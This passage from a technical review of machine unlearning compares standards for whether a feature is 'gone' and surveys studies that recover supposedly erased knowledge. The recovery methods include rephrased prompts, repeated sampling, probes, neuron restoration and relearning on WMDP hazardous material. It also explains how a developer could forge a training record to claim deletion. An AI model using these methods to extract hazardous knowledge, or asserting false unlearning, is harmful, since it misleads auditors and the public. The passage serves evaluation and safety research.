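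That network had about 20,000 weights. Koloskova and colleagues warn that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows. The method adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise increases with the square root of the number of weights. At the same variance, the noise would be over 600 times as long in a model with 8 billion weights, while C₀ would still limit the useful signal to the same length.

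Researchers can certify unlearning in larger models by limiting the certificate to a small part of the model. Koloskova and colleagues trained a three-layer head on a frozen image network. Their guarantee covers the whole model because the frozen part was trained only on public data, none of which had to be forgotten. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using a linear head on the frozen representations of a 3-billion-parameter model. If a language model's hazardous knowledge is in the frozen part, a certificate for the head doesn't cover it.

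Even a valid proof may not apply to the released file. Zhao and colleagues point out that proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Over a series of deletions, rounding errors can build up in the stored equations, so a model that solves those equations perfectly can still be too far from the retrained solution.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, still treats certification as a barrier to overcome for large generative models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes two practical obstacles. First, some methods with exact guarantees work only if the developer prepared for deletion during training, for example by training separate networks on separate portions of the data, so that only one needs retraining. Nobody can add this preparation to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B. Second, these methods and their approximations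 require a great deal of computation at that scale.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that are often both called "unlearning": removal, which is meant to eliminate the influence of training data on the weights, and suppression, which is meant to stop the model from producing certain content. These goals correspond to the counterfactual and behavioural standards, respectively. Bogen and colleagues count many weight edits as suppression because those edits come with no guarantee about the influence of the data.

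Suppression doesn't imply removal, since a filter can block an answer that the weights still encode. A filter may even depend on the unwanted knowledge. One that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the complete system still has the concept even if the image generator doesn't.

Removal doesn't imply suppression either, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some showing the character, and the model can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked. A language model retrained without a particular phone number could likewise produce it, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

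Deleting more data can make such outputs less likely, but it is hard to know where to stop. To keep an image generator from producing Spider-Man, a developer could delete every picture of a comic book, a spider or a person in red and blue, but the model would lose much unrelated ability. The same problem arises with dangerous chemistry. Bogen and colleagues note that a high school curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

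Users can also reintroduce removed information through a prompt. A model retrained without one person's medical records may still infer that person's health by combining details in the prompt with what it learned from similar people. The counterfactual standard permits this because it compares a model's weights with those of the retrained model, which would make the same inference.

### Four hard cases

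The following cases pull the standards apart. "Gone" means that the model meets the standard.

| Case | Behavioural | Representational | Counterfactual | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that answers only after a password | Gone if X excludes the password | Gone if the inputs exclude the password | Not gone | Depends on whether recovery may use the password |
| A random network from which a probe reads the feature | Gone | Not gone | Gone | Gone |
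| A model that infers a fact it never saw | Not gone | Not gone | Gone | Depends on the comparison model |
| A retrained network with the same weights as a masked one | Gone | Not gone | Gone after retraining; the mask matches it only for some data | Gone |

For the password case, suppose that a unit in the skin classifier computes

ReLU(r + 10p − 10),

where r is the strength of the ruler, always below 10, and p is 1 if the input contains a password and 0 if it doesn't. For our patient, with r = 3, the unit's output is 3 with the password and 0 without it. On inputs without the password, the output is zero for everyone, so not even the most flexible predictor could read the ruler from this unit. Fine-tuning on such inputs doesn't revive the unit, because ReLU has a gradient of zero there. The unit can therefore pass three of the standards until someone uses the password. It fails the counterfactual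 one on any inputs, provided that training without the forgotten data would not have produced it.

A real language model is unlikely to separate locked and unlocked behaviour so neatly, and fine-tuning might break the lock. Even so, behavioural tests could miss the locked behaviour. A locked model fails the standard if X includes every possible prompt, but nobody can test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token passwords.

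Suppose the random network's first layer computes s + r and s − r, where s is the evidence from the lesion and r is the signal from the ruler, and its readout weights start at zero. Every patient gets the same score, but a linear probe can recover r exactly by taking half the difference between the two activations. The network also meets the counterfactual and recovery-cost standards, because it has never been trained and so never learned the feature. The representational standard is therefore too strict here as a test of forgetting. A fairer test would compare how well a probe does on the altered network and on a random or retrained one. The strict version still makes sense for hospitals that share activations and don't want recipients to detect a chest tube from them, wherever the information comes from.

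*Position* gives an example of the inferred fact. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can work out that the tower is in the French capital. If the forget set is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the French capital," retraining without it meets the counterfactual standard perfectly, but the model still gives the answer. Whether the model meets the recovery-cost standard depends on what "never had it" refers to. If the comparison model never had the sentence, it also answers at once, so neither model needs training to recover the fact and the standard is met. If the comparison model lacks the fact itself, it would need training, and by that measure the fact isn't gone.

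In the last case, the two-number network, the retrained readout had the same weights as the edited one, so a probe can still read the ruler in both. The ruler is easy to recover from the edited network, but no easier than from the retrained network used for comparison, so both meet the recovery-effort standard.

Only the counterfactual standard can distinguish the two procedures, because it applies to every training set. For these patients, setting the ruler's weight to zero gives the same result as retraining. If the retained patients had come from a clinic where rulers carried useful information, retraining would have given the ruler a nonzero weight, and the results would have differed.

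Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can come from training with or without the data to be forgotten. Training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of examples at each step. Gradients of 1 and 3 have the same average as gradients of 2 and 2, so one batch can replace another without changing the step. A company could keep its model unchanged and present a plausible training record that omits the examples it was asked to forget. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that weights can't prove unlearning, and that unlearning only makes sense as a claim about the algorithm someone ran.

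Forging undermines any definition that requires only that retained data could have produced the weights. It is less of a problem for the distributional version, which also depends on how likely those weights would be under ordinary training with random batches. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could choose its batches so that even the distributions match, but that would change the training procedure, which must stay fixed under the counterfactual standard.

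### A difference of kind or of degree

Bogen and colleagues treat removal and suppression as different in kind, and the random network supports this view. It meets the counterfactual standard exactly, yet a probe reads the feature from it perfectly, and no choice of tolerance could make those two results agree. Training also either used a particular record or did not, however little the record changed the weights. A mask that someone can switch off leaves the entire feature available, which seems different from leaving a small part of it.

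Nearly every standard that researchers can apply to a large network allows some tolerance. The tolerance depends on ε and δ in certified unlearning, on the class of predictors in a probe test, and on the budget in a recovery test. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they intend removal or suppression, but describes complete and irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee. If removal in practice always means removal to within some tolerance, a very thorough suppression might differ from it only in degree.

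A calculation makes this argument more precise. Suppose that the ruler reaches an activation multiplied by a weight u, along with random noise. If the ruler's strength and the noise both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the activation contains

½ ln(1 + u² / 0.01)

nats of information about the ruler. This is 2.31 for u = 1, 0.35 for u = 0.1 and 0.005 for u = 0.01. The information fades gradually, with no point at which suppression turns into removal. Without noise, the answer is different. Multiplying the activation by 100 would then restore a ruler signal that an edit had reduced to a hundredth, and only u = 0 would destroy it. Real activations contain rounding errors and interference from other features, so the gradual picture is usually closer to the truth.

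The four standards differ in kind, because they concern outputs, activations, training history and the effort of recovery. A feature can fully meet one and fail another, and within each standard it can be more or less gone. A developer therefore has to choose a standard before choosing a threshold. Someone who withdraws consent for the use of their data needs the counterfactual standard, even if the model can still guess the same facts. The behavioural standard may be enough for a hospital with a skin classifier. A company that removes a language model's knowledge of pathogens before publishing its weights needs the behavioural and recovery-cost standards together, with a comparison model that lacks that knowledge. The counterfactual standard wouldn't be enough for that company, because the model might learn the same thing from the retained data.

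## Evidence from outputs and from inside the network

Each of the four standards is a claim about every input, predictor or procedure in some set, so evidence against it can be much stronger than evidence for it. One valid recovery of a feature refutes the claim that the feature is gone, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the claim because a different method might work.

A recovery is valid if the feature came from the model under test. But the right answer could also come from the prompt, something the researchers inserted into the network, a lucky guess, or facts the developer wanted to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested unlearning on encyclopedic facts and found that models can infer a seemingly erased fact from related ones, including some they hold with low confidence.

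Suppose a test recovers 80 per cent of hidden features and also reports a recovery in 5 per cent of models that lack the feature. A reported recovery multiplies the odds that the feature is hidden by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and a failure to recover it multiplies the odds that it is gone by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. Developers can check the 5 per cent figure by running the test on models that never had the feature. The 80 per cent figure is harder to check because it depends on the hiding mechanism, which may be new. If the test recovers only 20 per cent of features hidden that way, a failure multiplies the odds by just 0.95/0.8 = 1.19. Repeating the test adds little, since it will probably fail again for the same reason.

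The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting. Researchers therefore use several kinds of tests, which require different levels of access to the model.

### Asking the question differently

Anyone who can use a model can test its outputs. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on all 4,000 questions and answers in TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. They then applied six unlearning methods to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors.

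The study's main standard measure, forget quality, compares a model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model trained only on the authors outside that set. A score near 1 means the two behave alike. Two of the methods alter the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. They scored 0.27 and 0.41 with 2 authors to forget, and below 0.01 with 20. The other four methods fine-tune the model, and most of them scored above 0.9.

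The researchers then attacked the fine-tuned models with 40 questions about two authors the models were supposed to have forgotten. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, trying again when an attempt failed. A third scored how much of the right answer each response contained, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Recovered answers (%) |
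|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |

SimNPO's forget quality was almost perfect, yet its recovery rate was only 13 points lower than with no unlearning. Recovery also depended on the question format. Multiple-choice versions recovered between 45 and 70 per cent of the answers, less on average than any other format, so a benchmark that uses only multiple choice may miss many answers that can still be recovered.

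When the researchers only translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, about 3 per cent of the responses counted as leaks. They scored these responses by word overlap, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. A developer who had tried only translations would have reported that these models leaked almost nothing.

The recovery rates are uncertain. A person who checked ten of the responses agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. One response said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, but the scoring model still gave it 0.739. Other answers were correct but easy to guess, including the example Gupta and colleagues present in most detail, that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The model unlearned with NPO provides better evidence. It reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about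 how another author's parents had influenced his writing. It is very unlikely to have done so by chance, so that fact had not been removed.

To interpret the overall rates, we would need to know how often the same attack appears to succeed on a model that never learned about the two authors. If it never did, NPO would have left 72.8/87.5 = 83 per cent of the original leakage in place. If it did 60 per cent of the time, NPO would have left (72.8 − 60)/(87.5 − 60) = 47 per cent. Leakage scores for the same question and style were only weakly correlated between methods (between −0.02 and 0.29), which suggests that guessing isn't the main explanation, since guessing should make the same easy questions leak from every model.

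A tester can also ask the same question many times. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers per question from a smaller Llama model trained on TOFU. Their paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, is different from the one on encyclopedic facts.

| Unlearning method | Leakage on the ordinary test (%) | Leakage over 64 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.3 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 |
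| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 |

RMU's score over 64 samples is higher than the original model's. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge about the authors, so some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses. A model with a 2 per cent chance of guessing correctly on each try has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of giving at least one correct answer in 64 tries. Taking more samples makes a test more sensitive but also increases the rate of false recoveries.

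### Image generators that pass one test and fail another

The type of input matters as much as the number of attempts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) studies image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. It distinguishes two ways such a generator might stop drawing, say, a church. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the process towards churches, but the generator could still draw one. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards churches, but pictures of churches have become so unlikely that the generator draws something similar instead.

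Lu and colleagues used seven erasure methods to remove ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. For the second column, the researchers searched for an input that would bring the concept back. For the third, the original generator did the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited one finished the picture, and for the fourth, the researchers added extra noise at each step. The last column shows how well the generator could still draw unrelated concepts.

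| Method | Plain prompt | Searched input | Started picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

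Every method passes the test with a plain prompt. UCE, the closed-form edit that changes only the connection from the prompt, then fails badly, as one would expect of avoidance. RECE is more troubling because its result depends on how the tester searches for inputs. The search in the table recovered the concept in 58.2 per cent of pictures, but another search recovered it in only 7.2 per cent, so a tester who used only that search would have thought RECE fairly thorough. Even the most resistant methods had exceptions, including one case in which extra noise brought back a church after both searches had failed.

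Some of these recoveries may not be valid. A picture that the original generator has started already contains traces of the concept. With STEREO, the recovery rate rose from 3.2 per cent when the original generator ran the first 5 steps to 21.2 per cent when it ran the first 10, so the edited generator may only have been finishing the original's picture. Running the same test on a generator that never learned the concept would show how much of the recovery comes from those first steps. In the noise test, the researchers ran the generator several times and kept the picture closest to the concept, which makes chance matches more likely.

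In another of their tests, the generators had to fill in a hidden part of a picture. The classifier recognised the concept in at least 61.7 per cent of the results for every method, compared with 77.7 per cent for the original generator. These scores can mislead because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had supplied. The filled-in areas are more informative. The generator edited with task vectors, which had done well against the searches, still completed a recognisable copy of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

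Low recovery rates can also be misleading, because the three most resistant methods did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A generator that draws everything worse will draw fewer churches under any test, whether or not the edit specifically removed the concept of a church. Running the same recovery attempts on a concept the generator should have kept would help to separate removal from general damage.

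### How language models hide an answer

A tester who can see a language model's probabilities doesn't have to rely on its final answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used this approach at Anthropic to examine public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The detailed figures below come from a Chinese press report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

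A model normally takes the WMDP test by choosing a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

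This result is suggestive but needs a baseline. Suppose the original model has learned the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the other 700, getting 175 of them right. A second model that has lost all 300 facts but kept the same guessing biases, such as favouring long answers, would still favour the right answer on those 175 and would get about 75 of the 300 right by chance. It would therefore match the original on about 250 of the 475 questions that the original answered correctly, or 53 per cent, which is already "most" of them. A model trained without the cybersecurity texts would provide the actual baseline.

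The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Unlearning had shifted their activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed only that direction. The right answer then ranked first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. One direction shared by every question can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the answers must have come from the model, which makes this a valid recovery.

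According to 凤凰网, the models hid their knowledge in two main ways:

- In some models, cybersecurity text worked like the trigger of a backdoor. When it appeared in the input, it set off activity that disrupted the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test belonged to this group.
- In others, the right answer emerged partway through the layers and then lost its lead near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR worked this way. They had strengthened a set of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50 and in TAR's case by several hundred.

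The trigger mechanism explains how a model can do badly on a whole subject without losing any particular fact. It may also explain why some tests miss the knowledge, since any question about cybersecurity sets off the disruption, however the tester words it. With the second mechanism, the middle layers are a better place to look for the knowledge than the output.

In several of the unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. Those neurons probably blocked the answers rather than stored the facts. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to 凤凰网, the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The strength of the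 evidence depends on what the researchers restored. If they reset the neurons' weights, the recovered answers came from the unlearned model, but if they copied activations from the original model for each question, those activations could have carried some of the answers.

Gradient ascent appeared to destroy the learned feature in Lu and colleagues' image generators, but in these language models it appeared to block the feature near the output. The two studies used different tests, but the contrast is a reason not to infer whether a feature was removed or suppressed from the name of the method alone.

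### Neurons that learn to cancel knowledge

*Erase or Hide?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a closely related mechanism. Widely used unlearning methods create what it calls "spurious unlearning neurons", which counteract the knowledge and leave it in place. Suppose that one neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning can cancel this in two ways:

| | Knowledge neuron | Second neuron | Total | Total with the second neuron off |
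|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge erased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge hidden | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

Output tests measure only the total of the neurons' contributions, which is the same whether unlearning suppresses the knowledge or removes it. Measuring each neuron's contribution distinguishes the two. The paper's method, Ssiuu, adds a penalty during unlearning that discourages the negative contributions that suppress knowledge, so training has to weaken the knowledge itself.

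Measuring contributions has limits too, because researchers have to choose which inputs to use. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, from the same conference, avoids this by using a two-layer network in which researchers can read the encoded knowledge directly from the weights. The researchers applied standard unlearning methods to this network, checked whether each method had removed a concept or only inhibited its expression, and found that knowledge can persist despite unlearning.

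If researchers understand everything a network's weights encode, evidence that a concept is absent can be almost as convincing as evidence that it is present. They don't have to worry that an untried method would recover it. Nobody can yet read a large language model this completely, so for these models evidence of absence is still weaker than evidence of presence.

### What a probe shows about use

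A tester with access to activations can train a probe to look for a feature that never reaches the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a probe can find information that no test of the outputs could. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For example, scores of (1, 0) and (6, 5) both give the first token a probability of 73 per cent. If moving the activation along some direction v raises all scores equally, nothing stored along v affects the output.

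Their theorem covers directions that raise the scores almost equally, with no score departing from the common change by more than ε. It gives two bounds:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

The first bound is an upper limit on how much the next token Z reveals about a fact S in a given context C. The second is a lower limit on how much the activation R reveals about S. Here μ is how far the fact moves the activation along v, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread, and equals the variance when μ is normally distributed. If ε is zero, Z reveals nothing about S, but if μ is normal with a variance of 1 and τ is 0.1, R reveals at least ½ ln(101) ≈ 2.31 nats.

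The theorem shows that such a gap is possible, but not that unlearning usually produces one. It also assumes normal noise that is independent of the fact. For a fact with only a few possible values, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, N(μ) is zero and the second bound gives no guarantee. The reason for the gap still applies, because the earlier layers determine what the activations contain and the last layer determines which part of that reaches the output.

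To compare what real models output with what they still encode internally, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder on each layer's activations. They used 80 per cent of the questions a model was meant to forget for training and the rest for testing. Unlike most probes, which choose between fixed options, these decoders wrote out full answers. When asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, a model that had undergone unlearning with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder near the last layer gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, most unlearning methods left more of the forgotten material in the hidden layers than the models' answers suggested.

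The results for RMU depend heavily on the choice of probe. In earlier work, linear probes trained to answer multiple-choice questions from RMU's activations recovered little. The RMU model also answered only 31.2 per cent of ordinary multiple-choice biology questions correctly, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO, which made RMU look more effective. But the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two.

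A decoder can also learn facts from its own training data. The TOFU forget set in this experiment had 20 questions about each of 20 authors. Unless the researchers split the data by author, a decoder could learn about an author from the training questions and use this to answer the test questions. Training the same decoder on a model that never saw these authors would measure that effect.

The bracket and object-counting experiments showed that neither a probe's success nor its failure proves whether a model uses a feature. Success means only that a new readout could use the information. That is still a concern for an open-weight model with hazardous knowledge, because someone else could train such a readout.

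Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed PARS, an unlearning method that trains the model to defeat such decoders. Passing probes similar to those used in training is weak evidence that a model would pass other tests. On TOFU, leakage over 64 sampled answers was still 73.7 per cent with PARS, compared with 75.9 per cent with NPO.

### Restoring a silent feature

Probes only read activations, whereas a restoration test changes them and checks whether the model's own later layers respond. The most systematic example is the experiment in which Jang and colleagues made classifiers recognise birds again. It covered 12 methods on a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model.

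The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the bird features. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose the 20 features that best distinguished birds from the other nine classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Switching these features off in the original classifier lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 points and changed its accuracy on other classes by less than a quarter of a point.

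For each photograph, the researchers ran the original and the unlearned network and changed each bird feature in the unlearned one to

f′ = fᵤ + 10(fₒ − fᵤ),

where fᵤ is its value in the unlearned network and fₒ its value in the original. With a factor of 1, the feature would simply take its original value. With a factor of 10, a feature that has fallen from 3 to 0 becomes 30, and one that has fallen from 3 to 2 becomes 12. The table shows accuracy on birds before the intervention and after it in each of three layers.

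| Method | Before (%) | Layer 8 (%) | Layer 9 (%) | Layer 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Retrain" | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 94.0 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Layer reset | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight of the 12 methods, including Retrain, exceeded 80 per cent in at least one layer. The same eight did so on ImageNette, a second set of photographs, where the forgotten class was petrol pumps. Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods only suppress a class.

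The surprising result is the one for Retrain, because that network was trained on the other nine classes and not on birds. However, it started from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs, so Jang and colleagues' explanation that bird features survived from pretraining is plausible.

The other explanation is that the intervention supplied the answer. The values inserted for each photograph came from a network that could recognise birds, and were scaled to up to ten times their normal strength. The retrained network only had to pass them on to the right output.

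Surviving features also don't fully explain why the network predicted "bird". Pretraining could have taught it to recognize birds, but not which of the new task's ten outputs stood for "bird". If the last layer was new, no training example had linked bird features to that output. The inserted features may have lowered the scores of the nine classes the network had trained on, leaving the unused "bird" output with the highest score.

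A large push doesn't make every network answer "bird". The network with reset layers received the same kind of tenfold push and never gave that answer, and Bad-T's accuracy went down. For Retrain, both explanations may be partly right: the later layers from pretraining carry bird features well, and the strong push accounts for the rest of the effect.

Retrain, the network that is supposed to represent perfect forgetting, never trained on the forgotten photographs. If it still reaches 95 per cent or more, a similar score for random labels can't show that unlearning left some influence of those photographs behind. In layer 8 on ImageNette, Retrain reached 43.4 per cent and only one of the other 11 methods scored higher, so by this measure nearly all of them were harder to restore than Retrain. The comparison depends heavily on the layer, since in layer 10 random labels reached 99.8 per cent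 and Retrain 99.0.

Several controls would help to decide between the explanations.

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Amplify the unlearned network's own bird features and copy nothing from the original | If birds return, the earlier layers still compute the features |
| Use a factor of 1 instead of 10 | If the recovery disappears, it depended on unnaturally large values |
| Insert random features of the same size | If the network answers "bird", the push matters more than its content |
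| Insert features from a bird photograph while the network sees a truck | If it answers "bird", the inserted values can decide the answer alone |
| Test a network that never saw birds, even in pretraining | The result to expect when no bird features survived |
| Silence and restore a class that the network should still know | If this fails, the test can't detect surviving features in that network |

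The first control is the most direct because it adds nothing from outside. Multiplying by 10 restores a feature that has fallen from 3 to 0.3, but no multiplication can restore one that has fallen to zero. The truck photograph serves the same purpose as the target-absent inputs that exposed the false recovery in the 16-feature network. The random features also matter because, as Jang and colleagues mention among their limitations, sparse autoencoders can find seemingly meaningful features even in untrained networks.

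The last control, restoring trucks in the same network, would clarify the result for layer reset, the only method that scored zero everywhere. Jang and colleagues interpret this as effective deletion. But layers retrained from random weights may learn different representations, so they might be unable to use features copied from the original network. The intervention would then fail even if the layers before the reset still encoded birds well. If restoring trucks works and birds still don't return, the zero is good evidence that the reset layers can no longer use bird features.

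## Evidence from further training

When researchers copy values into a network and it recognises birds again, the copied values may have supplied the answer. Relearning tests avoid this problem by training the model further and checking whether the lost feature returns. If a fact comes back after training on data that contains no information about it, the weights must still have held it.

In the older form of the test, researchers train a model on the forgotten material itself and count the steps it takes to relearn it. The count means little without a comparison model that never learned the material, which for a large language model usually requires a second pretraining run. Newer designs leave the forgotten fact out of the further training data, but they still depend on assumptions that can be wrong.

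| Premise | How it can fail | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The training doesn't teach the fact | The new data state the fact or make it easy to infer | Give the same training to a model that never had the fact |
| A higher score means that the fact returned | The model only answers more fluently or guesses better | Use the same comparison model, and answers that nobody could guess |
| If the weights hold the fact, the training will reveal it | Each fact has its own block, or the model has become hard to train | Hide a known fact and see whether the test finds it |

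### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

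I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the right answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collected facts that are independent of each other, made the language model Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, trained it again on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They used four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped so that different groups share little content, a filtered version of WMDP, and the birth years of invented people. The measure is

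recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The researchers gave the original model the same training because practice with the question format could help it too. They tested three unlearning methods (RMU, a version of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers) at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent in every case. With RMU on the historical dates, further training restored accuracy on the forgotten facts even after unlearning so strong that the model did no better than chance on the material it should have kept.

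The 88 per cent slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions have four options and guessing gets a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 70 per cent after retraining, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 61.6 per cent. That is 36.6 points above chance, compared with 45 for the original model, so the recovery rate above chance would be 81 per cent. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36 per cent.

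Training on some facts can bring back others because unlearning often hides them all in the same way. Suppose the score of a right answer is the sum of three terms: what the model has stored about the fact, a block shared by all the facts, and a block specific to that fact. The table shows what happens to a fact left out of the new training.

| State after unlearning | Stored | Shared block | Own block | Score before | Score after training on other facts |
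|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by a shared block | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hidden by its own block | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the other facts removes a block that all the facts share, so the left-out fact returns. But this training doesn't push the model to remove a block that affects only the left-out fact, so a fact hidden that way looks erased. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation and expect the test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place.

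To find out how serious this problem is, the researchers built a model that certainly still contained the knowledge after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on the invented birthdays, until it was 98 per cent accurate. Then they froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The model had to retain other birthdays of the same kind, which pushed it to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 32 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 92 per cent. The test can therefore detect knowledge that is suppressed person by person, at least in this artificial case.

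### Why the facts must be independent

The design works only if the training facts don't help a model work out the test facts. Invented birthdays meet this condition by construction, and Deeb and Roger checked it by giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays. It scored 31.2 per cent, but this was the highest result over several training settings, so some of the excess over the 25 per cent expected from guessing is probably luck. For the other three sets of questions, they had no such model and relied on choosing facts that seemed unrelated.

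Real hazardous knowledge is harder to divide because many WMDP questions test the same information or skill. Deeb and Roger filtered out these overlapping questions, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Their filter was deliberately strict and also discarded many suitable questions.

Skills may not divide into independent training and test sets. Learning to write one kind of program teaches much of what is needed to write another, so a model that improves on held-out programming tasks may have recovered the skill or learned it from the training examples. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. Roger (2024) is more hopeful in a companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, and argues that most skills depend on information that a developer could remove, such as Python syntax. A commenter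 on the post doubts that facts and skills are so alike, because research on the inner workings of models suggests that they use different kinds of circuits.

Another commenter suggests that the test may be too strict. Even if someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the rest of the model might still be arranged to fit the missing knowledge, and a little training on the books could restore it. A reply points out that an attacker could also exploit this remaining structure. For example, if an edit had replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, anyone who noticed could recover the facts by reversing the model's answers.

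A fact has been removed only if the weights no longer contain information about it. If unlearning leaves traces in the weights that depend on the right answers, the facts haven't been removed. If it leaves no such traces, training on other, independent facts can't steer the model towards the right answers. Fast relearning from the Harry Potter books doesn't by itself show that the facts remained, because the books supply the answers.

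### A comparison model that never had the data

Small image classifiers take little enough compute that researchers can train a comparison model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10, made them unlearn 500 photographs of aeroplanes, and compared them with a network trained from random weights without those photographs. They then trained all the networks further on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten photographs.

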